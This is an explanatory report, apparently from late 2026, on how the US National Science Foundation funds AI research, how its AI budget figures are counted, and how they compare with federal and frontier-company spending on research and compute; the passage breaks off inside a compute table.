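# US National Science Foundation funding for AI research and its effect on the pace of AI capabilities

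## How the National Science Foundation pays for AI research

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a federal agency, created by Congress in 1950, that pays for research and education in science and engineering outside medicine. It runs no laboratories of its own. Researchers, mostly at universities, propose projects, and NSF staff choose which to fund. The agency is a major source of federal money for university research, especially in mathematics, computer science and the social sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026).

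NSF has funded AI research since the early 1960s and now spends over $700 million a year on it, according to its web page *Super Intelligence*. In Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and NSF has been changing its web pages and new calls for proposals to match. The new term covers the same technologies, and agencies need not reword earlier grants, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

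NSF's awards are a research subsidy, which is public money or computing that the government provides for research, mainly as grants. Judging the subsidy requires knowing whether it changes how fast AI capabilities grow and whether it improves AI safety. An AI system's capability is what it can do, measured by the tasks it completes. AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, or to detect when they are not.

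Some people worry that public money speeds up the development of dangerous AI systems. In September 2026, amid calls from industry and government to pause the most advanced AI development, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, in the older sense of machines that surpass people in every domain, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If such fears are right, a grant that speeds up the field may do harm even when the science is good. Others worry about cuts, because a university group that studies how AI systems fail may have no other funder, and a lost grant can also mean students who never train in the field. Many supporters of NSF also worry more broadly that the United States could lose its lead in technology.

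Both worries depend on the money making a difference. If companies would have made the same advances at the same time without it, the subsidy does little to bring danger sooner, and cutting it would prevent little except the work that companies would not have done.

### Who receives the money, and who hands it out

Universities and colleges are the main recipients. In fiscal year (FY) 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, NSF evaluated 38,047 proposals from them and funded 7,506, about one in five, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). They received $6.7 billion in award funding that year. The legal recipient is the university rather than the individual scientist. The university pays the researchers and graduate students on the project, buys equipment and computing time, and keeps a share for overheads such as buildings and administration. Small businesses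 can also apply, through a separate programme that starts with a short pitch.

NSF is divided into directorates, each responsible for a group of fields. The Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering, which had $989 million in FY2024, is NSF's main funder of work on AI methods. The Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, which had $618 million, helps turn research into usable technology, often in partnership with companies. Other directorates also fund AI projects. A statistician who studies why learning algorithms work might apply to the mathematical and physical sciences directorate, and a roboticist to engineering. NSF calls AI a "Frontier Initiative", its label for a priority that spans directorates. Under that label it also pays for shared resources, including research centres called the National AI Research Institutes and the National AI Research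 Resource pilot, which gives researchers access to computing. In August 2026 it added a $100 million programme for regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, ExecutiveGov reported.

NSF plans to close its Directorate for Social, Behavioral, and Economic Sciences in FY2027 and move some continuing grants, such as those in cognitive science, to other parts of the agency. Researchers who study how people understand, trust or oversee AI systems would have to compete for funding in directorates with other priorities.

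By law, a director nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate runs NSF, and a National Science Board of 24 part-time experts helps set its policy. NSF has had no permanent director since April 2025. Brian Stone, its chief of staff, has performed the director's duties and plans to leave at the end of 2026, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats demand hearing for NSF director pick before committee vote*. In November a Senate committee dropped its vote on the President's nominee, James O'Neill. The administration had dismissed all 22 sitting board members on 24 April, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. In February 2026 NSF's staff was 65 percent of its size a year earlier, according to Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*.

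### One proposal, from call to publication

Suppose a computer scientist wants to study why language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, confidently state falsehoods. The scientist first looks for a solicitation, a call for proposals in which NSF sets out the subject and the rules. Applicants have at least 90 days to respond.

NSF solicitations differ in how much they leave to applicants. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) distinguishes investigator-driven calls, in which scientists choose their own questions, from NSF-directed calls, in which the agency sets the objective but not the method. The 12 calls that NSF issued in August 2026, worth more than $1.5 billion, are for foundational research across science and engineering, and applicants may request up to five years of support, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Opens $1.5B Foundational-Research Portfolio*.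 When scientists choose the question, NSF funds safety research only if someone proposes it and the proposal competes successfully with others in computing, so the agency has to solicit safety research specifically if it wants to fund more.

Once the university submits the proposal, a programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff, takes charge of it. The officer checks that it follows the rules, then finds experts to review it individually or as a panel. Reviewers apply two criteria, intellectual merit (what the project could add to knowledge) and broader impacts (what it could do for society). NSF frames broader impacts largely as benefits, so a reviewer who thinks a project could speed up the development of a dangerous capability can say so, but neither criterion is designed to assess that risk.

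Most NSF proposals used to need at least three outside reviewers. Since 8 December 2025, the minimum has been two reviewers under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), and NSF staff may do some of the reviewing. It is not quite clear how much, because the notice's explanation allows for one internal review but the rule itself sets no such limit. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, described a staff memo that requires only one outside reviewer in some cases. NSF also plans to try "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel would turn down.

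The reviewers' reports are advice to the programme officer, who also considers what else NSF is funding, how risky the idea is and whether the area needs building up. Top marks from every reviewer therefore do not guarantee an award. If the officer recommends one, the division director has to agree. *Changes to NSF peer review process*, an NSF staff memo posted by the University of Utah, adds a final sign-off by the agency's Chief Science Officer. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed that political appointees at research agencies vet grants for their fit with the President's priorities, according to *Trump taglia i finanziamenti alla ricerca di base*, a report by the Italian publication Galileo.

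The file then goes to a grants officer, the only person who can commit the government's money. NSF's page on the life of a proposal says the agency aims to give applicants an answer within six months, and that universities generally get their award within 30 days of the recommendation. Including the 90 days for writing the proposal, the process takes about ten months from solicitation to first payment, which is a long time in AI. Many applicants wait longer because they are rejected at first and apply again. Researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for every award, and only 36 percent of those who won their first award in 2020 did so on their first attempt.

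Two kinds of small grant are quicker to get because only NSF staff review the proposals. RAPID grants, for urgent work, now pay up to $300,000 for up to a year, and EAGER grants, for exploratory ideas, pay up to $400,000 for up to two years. Our computer scientist could use an EAGER grant to test a new way of detecting false answers before applying for a larger one.

The scientist files a progress report each year and, when the project ends, a final report and a short public account of the outcomes. Researchers deposit their papers in NSF's Public Access Repository. Under the December 2025 rules, they must make publications and the data behind them freely available at the time of publication, unless they justify an exception in advance. Anyone can then use the results, including the companies that train the most capable AI models. A method for catching false answers, for example, may make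 those companies' products safer, but also more useful and quicker to sell.

### Grants, cooperative agreements and X-Labs

Most NSF awards are grants. The researcher designs the project, and NSF covers its costs over an agreed period without directing the work. The researcher must make an honest effort and submit a report, but need not achieve a particular result. Under a cooperative agreement, NSF also funds a project over time, but its staff stay closely involved. The agency uses these agreements mainly for large projects such as research centres and major facilities, where it wants influence over plans and spending.

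NSF also uses a more flexible instrument called the "other transaction", a contract exempt from most of the standard rules for grants and government purchasing. NSF and the recipient can largely write their own terms. NSF uses it for X-Labs, an initiative first previewed in December 2025 under the name Tech Labs. When it launched X-Labs in May 2026, NSF announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years, separate from the $1.5 billion in the August calls. The money is for independent, full-time teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, who receive it as they reach agreed technical milestones.

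Under its X-Labs solicitation, NSF funds competing teams in stages. The first phase lasts about 9 to 12 months. NSF then makes a "go/no-go" decision, and teams that pass continue for about 24 to 36 months, with possible renewal. A team whose idea fails in the first year may lose its funding, whereas a grant holder can usually change course and keep the money.

NSF announced the first X-Labs topics, scientific instruments and quantum systems, in May 2026. In September it announced three more, including "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems". The agency wants these teams to go beyond papers and datasets and develop a technology until private investors will take it over. X-Labs work is therefore closer to product development than the work under a typical university grant, and a successful AI team would add to AI capabilities fairly directly. The payment method also allows safety work, provided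 that someone can define a successful result in advance. Stone presented X-Labs as an addition to university research rather than a replacement for it.

### From budget request to signed award

Public figures for NSF's budget in the same year can differ several-fold because they refer to different steps in the budget process. In his budget request for FY2026, which has no legal force, the President asked Congress for $3.9 billion, 57 percent less than the year before. Congress had already authorized $17.8 billion for that year in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but an authorization only permits spending up to an amount and supplies no money. The money comes from a separate law, called an appropriation. A House committee proposed $7.0 billion and a Senate committee $9.0 billion, and Congress settled on $8.75 billion, according to Granted, a vendor of services for grant applicants.

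NSF therefore received more than twice what the President had requested and about half of what the authorization allowed. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, traced the same pattern over twenty years. Authorizing laws gave the agency new duties without the money to match, while the appropriations committees kept defending it against the White House. Neither a large authorization nor a low request is a good guide to what researchers will get. For FY2027 the President has again requested a deep cut, to $3.96 billion, not counting $900 million for an Antarctic research ship.

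Congress usually funds a few broad NSF accounts, such as research or facilities, rather than specific subjects such as AI. NSF's managers decide how to divide most of the money among fields. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that even the August funding calls depend on annual appropriations (*NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*).

The last step is the obligation, when the agency legally commits money, for example by signing an award. Appropriated money does not always reach this step. For FY2025 Congress provided $234 million for large facilities as emergency spending, and President Trump cancelled it on the grounds that there was no emergency. According to Galileo, the journal Nature found in 2026 that NSF was on track to award its fewest new grants in four decades and seemed to be holding back about $1 billion for a White House initiative on advanced materials and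 AI.

NSF granted scientists 51 percent less in 2025 than its average for 2015 to 2024, according to Eos' *Trump terminates entire National Science Board*. This is hard to reconcile with the $6.7 billion in university awards that NSF lists for FY2025, unless the two figures cover different kinds of award or different months. New grants and total obligations can also diverge, because NSF commits the full sum for some grants at the start and funds others in yearly instalments. When it funds more multi-year grants in full at the start, the same appropriation produces fewer new awards, and laboratories spend the money over several years.

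## Counting the public money spent on AI research

Congress does not fund AI at NSF as a separate item, so the agency calculates its AI total by adding up the spending in each directorate that it classes as AI. The total therefore depends on how broadly the agency defines AI as well as on how much it spends.

### Three figures for one agency

NSF planned $965.18 million in AI funding for FY2025, from money Congress had already appropriated, and requested $655.23 million for FY2027. Its website gives the figure as "over $700 million each year", a rounded minimum that fits some years better than others. For FY2024, for example, the agency planned $635.65 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its FY2026 budget request.

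Between FY2024 and FY2025 the AI total rose by 52 percent, although NSF's overall budget shrank slightly. NSF may have moved money into AI from other subjects, but part of the rise probably comes from counting more of its existing work as AI. The FY2025 AI total is larger than the entire $932.72 million budget of NSF's computing directorate, which also funds computer science unrelated to AI. Much of the AI money must therefore come from other directorates, such as biology and engineering, where AI is often a tool for studying something else.

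NSF notes that its AI total may overlap with other topics and programmes. For example, if a team trains a model to predict which new alloys will resist heat, NSF can count the grant under both AI and advanced materials. This overlap is not a problem when measuring how much NSF research involves AI, but adding the AI total to NSF's totals for other topics could count the same money twice.

NSF's FY2027 request for AI, $655.23 million, is exactly what it requested for FY2026, and its requests for quantum science and biotechnology also repeat the previous year's. The figure is so better evidence of how the administration ranks AI against other subjects than of what NSF would fund. Under the request, AI funding would fall 32 percent from the FY2025 plan and NSF's total budget would fall 55 percent, so AI's share of the budget would rise from 11 to 17 percent. Compared with the FY2024 plan, the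 same $655 million was a 3 percent increase, which is how the Congressional Research Service described it in January 2026.

### What the AI money pays for

NSF describes its AI funding under three headings: research, education and training, and access to data and computing. It reports the amounts by directorate, so it gives no totals for these headings. The most detailed breakdown compares the FY2024 plan with the FY2026 request, which has the same total as the FY2027 request.

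| Part of NSF | FY2024 plan ($ million) | FY2026 request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 342.18 | 284.54 |
| Engineering | 77.80 | 83.19 |
| Mathematical and physical sciences | 73.07 | 90.07 |
| Technology, innovation and partnerships | 72.23 | 72.23 |
| Education | 35.00 | 35.00 |
| Biology | 20.00 | 50.00 |
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 12.42 | 15.00 |
| Geosciences, including polar programmes | 1.95 | 24.20 |
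| Integrative activities | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 635.65 | 655.23 |

Although the total would rise slightly, money would shift away from research on AI itself. Computing would lose 17 percent of its AI money, while biology would get two and a half times as much as before and geosciences about twelve times as much. The administration also wanted to cut the whole computing directorate by 65 percent, to $346 million. AI would then take up more than four fifths of the directorate's budget, compared with about a third in FY2024, leaving little for the rest of computer science.

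Fundamental research is the broadest of NSF's three headings. It covers machine learning, language technologies, computer vision, robotics, new hardware and the theory of AI algorithms, as well as making AI systems interpretable, robust and controllable. The computing directorate's $342 million is the closest available measure of this spending, but it leaves out some theoretical work funded under mathematics and some robotics funded under engineering, and it includes shared equipment and networks.

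The National AI Research Institutes both develop AI and apply it. NSF started the programme in FY2019 to create national hubs where universities work with public agencies, companies and nonprofits. Each institute does "use-inspired" research, meaning that its members choose fundamental problems with a practical application in mind, for instance in agriculture or health. For FY2027, NSF wants new institute funding to go to AI for science and to the combination of AI with quantum technology. It expects to spend almost $200 million that year on all its centre programmes, including centres for materials and quantum research, so the AI Institutes would get less than that, or under a third of the AI request.

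The table lists $35 million for education in each year, about 5 percent of the total. This covers the education directorate's AI work, which includes both research on using AI in teaching and the training of future AI researchers. The true amount spent on training is larger because research grants also pay graduate students, and most of the training that young AI researchers get on those grants is counted as research. NSF estimated that it paid 40,200 graduate students across all fields in FY2025.

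NSF's AI budget breakdown has no separate line for computing and data. The AI total includes the National AI Research Resource, and NSF also plans "Programmable Cloud Labs", automated laboratories in which researchers can test AI-based technologies. NSF funds large construction projects from a separate account, which does not appear in the AI breakdown. It requested $81.45 million for FY2027 for one of these projects, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility. AI researchers may well use the facility, so the AI total can understate public spending on their work as well as overstate it.

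A grant to improve how language models reason plainly bears on general AI capability, but a grant to count penguins with an existing image classifier hardly does. The computing directorate's share gives a first estimate of the relevant funding, $342 million for FY2024. If its share of the total stayed at 54 percent, the FY2025 figure would be about $520 million. A second estimate comes from federal accounting, since agencies separately report projects whose main purpose is AI. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* lists $494 million of this "core AI" research for NSF in the President's request for FY2025.

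The two methods give fairly similar results, although they are not independent, since the computing directorate probably funds most of NSF's core AI work. A defensible range is $340 million to $520 million a year. This range still overstates the money that advances capability, because it includes research on interpretability and robustness, some shared equipment, and many projects whose results AI developers never use. Citing the full $965 million as spending on more capable AI probably overstates that spending by a factor of two or more.

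The number of AI grants is harder to estimate than the amount spent. The average NSF research grant in the FY2025 plan was worth $192,400 a year and lasted three years. At that size, $965 million would fund about 5,000 grants at a time. The FY2027 request, which assumes slightly larger grants, would fund about 3,000. The real numbers are lower because institutes and computing facilities receive far more money than an average grant provides.

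### NSF's place in federal AI research

NSF accounts for a small part of federal research spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) estimated total federal research and development funding at $192.2 billion in FY2025, including about $92 billion for the Department of Defense and about $7 billion for NSF. For core AI research, however, Federal Budget IQ ranked NSF first in the FY2025 request, with $494 million. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology, was second with $314 million. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had $309 million, the rest of the Defense Department $233 million, the Department of Energy $187 million and the Department of Agriculture $104 million.

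These six entries total $1.64 billion. NSF accounts for 30 percent of that and the two defence entries for a third. NSF matters more to universities than its ranking suggests. In FY2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information sciences, according to *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a hearing on the FY2027 budget.

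The term "core AI" comes from NITRD, the programme through which federal agencies coordinate computing research. Agencies report a project as core AI if its primary emphasis is AI, and as "AI crosscut" if it involves AI but its primary emphasis is something else, such as health or robotics. In the FY2025 request, NIH had $309 million of core AI spending and $808 million of crosscut spending, which put it below NSF on core AI alone but above it when crosscut spending was included. Core AI spending is usually the better measure for questions about AI capability, because most of the NIH crosscut pays for medicine.

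Defence is the least certain part of the count. The Pentagon also buys AI systems and builds the infrastructure to run them, and its budget mixes this spending with development work. Public accounts also leave out classified projects. The $547 million for DARPA and the rest of the department is therefore a minimum for military AI research.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards, has a much smaller AI budget but tests the most capable models. Congress gave it $56 million for AI-related work in FY2026, and the President requested $73 million for FY2027. Most of the increase would go to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose budget would rise to $27 million. The centre evaluates advanced American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. NIST would also add 34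 AI staff. The same request would cut NIST's overall budget by 54 percent, making this a rare case in which the administration wants to spend more on AI research at an agency it wants to cut.

#### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific discovery with AI. It had no defined budget at first. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on it, as Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reported. This sum is more than the President requested for all of NSF in FY2027.

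Kratsios said the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so it is not an addition to the sums above, and some of it may already be in those agencies' AI totals. NSF's contribution includes autonomous experiments and extremely large scientific datasets designed for advanced AI systems. In a July 2025 law, Congress gave the Department of Energy $150 million for an "American science cloud" that will give researchers AI computing, according to *$150M DOE Science Cloud Anchors New Federal AI Push* (Almeida, 2026).

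Most of this money would go toward applying AI to science rather than improving AI in general. The datasets are an exception, because developers could train general models on them. Automated laboratories could also make AI more capable by letting it run experiments and learn from the results.

#### The $32 billion target

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, urged the government to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in FY2026. The FY2025 budget request included $1.09 billion for core AI research at NSF, NIH and the Departments of Energy and Agriculture. Adding the NIH crosscut and the rest of NSF's FY2025 AI total gives about $2.4 billion, or 7 percent of the FY2026 target.

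This estimate leaves out smaller agencies and the crosscut spending of the Departments of Energy and Agriculture, but it relies partly on a budget request that Federal Budget IQ expected Congress not to meet in full. FY2025 is a reasonable substitute for FY2026 because Congress changed the budgets of NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy's research programmes by 3 percent or less between the two years. Even if actual spending were twice the estimate, it would be less than a sixth of the target.

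The comparison is useful mainly for showing that the federal government did not carry out the commission's plan. It does not show that the United States underspent by $30 billion, because the commission chose its figure as a national ambition, years before companies started to spend such sums themselves. At that level, AI would have taken almost a third of all federal research spending outside the Defense Department, which came to about $100 billion in FY2025.

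### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the administration proposed to cut NSF's budget by more than half but asked Congress to keep funding for AI and quantum research at current levels. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) put the cut at $4.9 billion, while the Congressional Research Service put it at $5.2 billion, or 57 percent. The difference matches the cancelled $234 million for large facilities, which only the Congressional Research Service included in the starting budget.

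Congress rejected the cut when it passed the spending law that President Trump signed on 23 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The law gave NSF $8.75 billion, including $7.18 billion for its main research account, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*. The total was 1 percent less than NSF could use in FY2025, or 3 percent less than its FY2025 funding including the cancelled money.

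By May 2025 NSF had halted grants that conflicted with the President's executive orders. The administration mainly targeted projects connected with diversity or climate, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. Most research on AI methods falls outside those subjects, so AI probably lost a smaller share of its grants to cancellation than education or the social sciences did. Research on bias in AI systems was at greater risk.

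Delays in NSF funding affect every field, including AI. At the July 2026 hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, and about large gaps between planned and actual spending for 2026. He said he did not know the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. FedScoop reported that the advocacy project Grant Witness has found signs that the administration is withholding money at several science agencies. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who will probably chair the House science committee from January, plans to investigate and wants laws that specify in more detail how agencies spend their money.

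NSF also has about a third fewer staff to make awards. Whether a grant goes out before the fiscal year ends may depend on two weeks of a programme officer's time, so a smaller staff can slow spending even when nobody intends to withhold it. The dismissal of the National Science Board has affected individual grants less, because staff approve them. House appropriators proposed raising the board's budget by $50,000 despite the dismissal (FABBS, *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF*, 2026).

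On 9 November 2026, researchers sued to stop the planned closure of the NSF's social science directorate, arguing that it is illegal (Muyskens 2026, *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*). The directorate funds 64 percent of US social science research but contributes little of the public money spent on AI research.

NSF estimates that under the President's FY2027 request it would make 2,900 competitive awards, down from 7,400 in the FY2025 plan, and fund 8 percent of proposals, down from 19 percent. It would fund 13,000 graduate students, down from 40,200, and 1,000 postdoctoral researchers, down from 4,500. These figures cover all fields. Because the request protects AI relative to other subjects, AI researchers would do better than average, but most would still find it much harder to win a grant.

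#### Where the FY2027 budget stands in December 2026

Congress has not settled NSF's budget for FY2027, which began on 1 October. House appropriators proposed $7 billion, 20 percent less than in FY2026. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives the proposed total as $8.8 billion.

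By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate had passed none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The government is running until 11 December on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly extends the previous year's funding. NSF can therefore keep spending at roughly its FY2026 rate, but it cannot be sure of its total for the year.

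Another stopgap funding bill is the most likely next step. In early December, The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action* reported that negotiators were discussing one that would last until late March. The main obstacle was a dispute over the war in Iran. If the talks fail, part of the government will shut down for the third time in 2026, as Trapnell (2026) pointed out in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*.

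A stopgap spending bill lasting into March would leave the final decision to the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Democrats want to block the White House proposal to give political appointees more control over grants. They also want to restrict "pocket rescissions", in which the administration cancels money too late in the fiscal year for Congress to respond. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) cautions that they will still need 60 Senate votes and the President's signature.

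NSF's final FY2026 funding was much closer to the Senate committee's proposal than to the House committee's. As a rough guide, a similar compromise for FY2027 would give NSF about $8.6 billion. Its AI spending would then depend mainly on how the agency divides the money and how much of it reaches researchers.

### Common counting errors

Most misleading figures for public AI spending come from a few mistakes:

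- Treating a request as spending. For FY2027 the Pentagon asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to* reported. A writer who counts this as federal AI research makes two errors at once, because the sum is only a request and would mainly buy infrastructure.

- Treating an authorization as spending. In the CHIPS and Science Act, Congress authorized $3.55 billion for NSF's technology directorate in FY2025. The directorate's actual plan for that year was $618 million, about a sixth as much.

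- Adding up totals that overlap. For FY2025, NSF lists $965 million for AI, $365 million for quantum science, $579 million for advanced materials and manufacturing, and $413 million for biotechnology. It also lists $1.96 billion for computing and networking research. The sum is $4.3 billion, nearly half of NSF's budget, but one project on AI for new materials can appear in three of the five totals.

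- Comparing a multi-year award with an annual budget. NSF's first investment in nine Regional Innovation Engines, which are local technology partnerships, was $135 million over two years, or about $68 million a year. The same problem arises with ordinary grants. An average grant in the FY2025 plan is worth $577,000 over its life but only $192,400 in any one year.

- Counting other people's money as NSF's. The same nine partnerships attracted more than $1.5 billion in matching commitments from companies, nonprofits and state and local governments. NSF presents this as a result of its investment, and some of it may be, but the federal government did not pay it.

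- Taking a plan for a record of what happened. The $965 million is how NSF planned to divide its FY2025 money. Cancelled grants and late awards can make its actual obligations lower.

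## Comparing public grants with what AI companies spend

NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in FY2025, which is a lot for university research but little beside the budgets of frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models. The comparison depends on which company figure is used, because reports on the industry mix research budgets, the cost of training a model, data centre construction, money from investors and promises to buy computing in future years. NSF seems to outspend OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on one of these measures, while on another its funding is about a thousandth of the total.

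### What each company figure measures

Research and development (R&D) is the part of a company's spending most comparable to a research grant. Both pay for researchers and the computing they use, and companies report R&D spending annually. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024, TechSpot reported. That was more than half of the roughly $34 billion the company spent that year, according to TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because company R&D also includes the work of turning a model into a product.

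The cost of training a released model is a poor substitute for a company's total research spending, because the company first runs experiments, generates artificial data and trains models that it never publishes. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models made up about 10 percent of research spending on computing power at OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, which is also Chinese. For the Chinese companies, they took research spending from stock-market documents and worked out training costs from the size of each model, so those percentages have wide margins of error.

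OpenAI spent twelve times as much on R&D as the $636 million NSF planned to spend on AI in FY2024. Comparing NSF's plan only with OpenAI's final training runs, which cost about $500 million in 2024, would wrongly suggest that NSF spent more.

Construction figures, by contrast, overstate annual spending on frontier research. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, expected worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Companies use much of this equipment to serve customers, choose advertisements or rent out to others, rather than for frontier research. The equipment also lasts for years, so one year's spending covers several years of use.

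Investors fund a company based on what they expect it to earn later. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised $30 billion in February 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026), and $65 billion in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the securities filing quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In November it sought to raise more through a share sale and a private placement worth up to $90.4 billion, including shares that existing owners would sell.

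Purchase commitments extend furthest into the future. In its filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run to 2045. Anthropic can leave some contracts early, including one with SpaceX that it can end on 90 days' notice from 2027, but a $110 billion contract with Amazon lasts until 2036, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (2026). A week before the filing, the total was $895.4 billion, which excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under deals with no fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s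 S-1*.

Adding these figures together counts the same money several times. Google, for example, invests in Anthropic, builds data centres and rents computing power to Anthropic, which records part of the rent as R&D. The cost of the same chips can appear under investment, construction, commitments and research.

### NSF's AI money as a share of company research

NSF planned to spend $965.18 million on AI in FY2025, or about five cents for every dollar of the $19.18 billion OpenAI spent on research in calendar year 2025. The fiscal and calendar years overlap by nine months. The ratio was eight cents the year before, and it fell because OpenAI's research spending more than doubled while NSF's AI total grew by half.

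Anthropic's research spending has to be estimated. The company had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, so its costs were about $12.6 billion. These included a $1.5 billion legal settlement and at least $1.0 billion for running Claude for customers, the first-half figure in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That leaves at most about $10.1 billion for R&D. The low estimate is $4.1 billion, which is what Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent on research compute alone. The two companies together spent between $23 billion and $29 billion on research, and NSF's share falls to between 3.3 and 4.1 cents on the dollar.

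Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the AI arm of SpaceX) have resources comparable to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic had about 48 percent of the five companies' combined compute at the end of 2025. If research spending follows the same proportions, the five spent $49 billion to $61 billion, and NSF's plan is just under 2 percent of that. Estimating spending from compute is rough because Google and Meta own most of their chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs.

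NSF spends $340 million to $520 million a year on AI methods research alone, roughly one cent for each dollar the five companies spend on research. The main federal agencies together requested $1.64 billion for core AI research in FY2025, or about three cents per dollar of the companies' research spending.

| Company figure | Amount ($ billion) | NSF's AI total as a share | NSF's AI methods research as a share |
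|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's R&D, 2025 | 19.2 | 5.0% | 1.8–2.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's R&D, 2025 | 23–29 | 3.3–4.1% | 1.2–2.2% |
| Five companies' R&D, 2025 (rough estimate) | 49–61 | 1.6–2.0% | 0.6–1.1% |
| Anthropic's commitments due in the year to September 2027 | 70.7 | 1.4% | 0.5–0.7% |
| Anthropic's funding rounds, February and May 2026 | 95 | 1.0% | 0.4–0.5% |
| All Anthropic's commitments, November 2026 | 900.9 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
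| World spending on AI chips and data centres, 2026 | about 1,000 | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

NSF's share shrinks about fiftyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, although its spending is the same in every row. The five-company estimate best indicates NSF's share of AI research as a whole. The last two rows mainly reflect how much computing the industry expects to sell.

The ratio is also falling quickly. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, or about $19.5 billion a year. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, as in 2025, the two companies will spend at least $44 billion. NSF would then spend about 2.2 cents for every dollar they spend, even if its AI funding stayed at the FY2025 level. This estimate probably understates the companies' growth, because Anthropic spent $9.86 billion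 on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than its total for the first half, according to Sacra. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5.0 billion of the third-quarter spending was for compute rented at short notice, which is five times NSF's annual AI funding.

Companies spend much of their research money on compute, whereas NSF mostly pays for people. In 2025, OpenAI spent $10.59 billion of its R&D money on payments to Microsoft, presumably mostly to rent data centres. The rest of its R&D spending came to $8.59 billion, and NSF's AI total was 11 percent of that. NSF therefore has more influence on how many people work on AI than on the size of the experiments they can run.

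### The gap in computing power

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak computing power of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives Epoch's estimates for the five companies, which are based on the companies' disclosures about electrical power, on financial filings and on Epoch's own study of large data centres.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 percent range |
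|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
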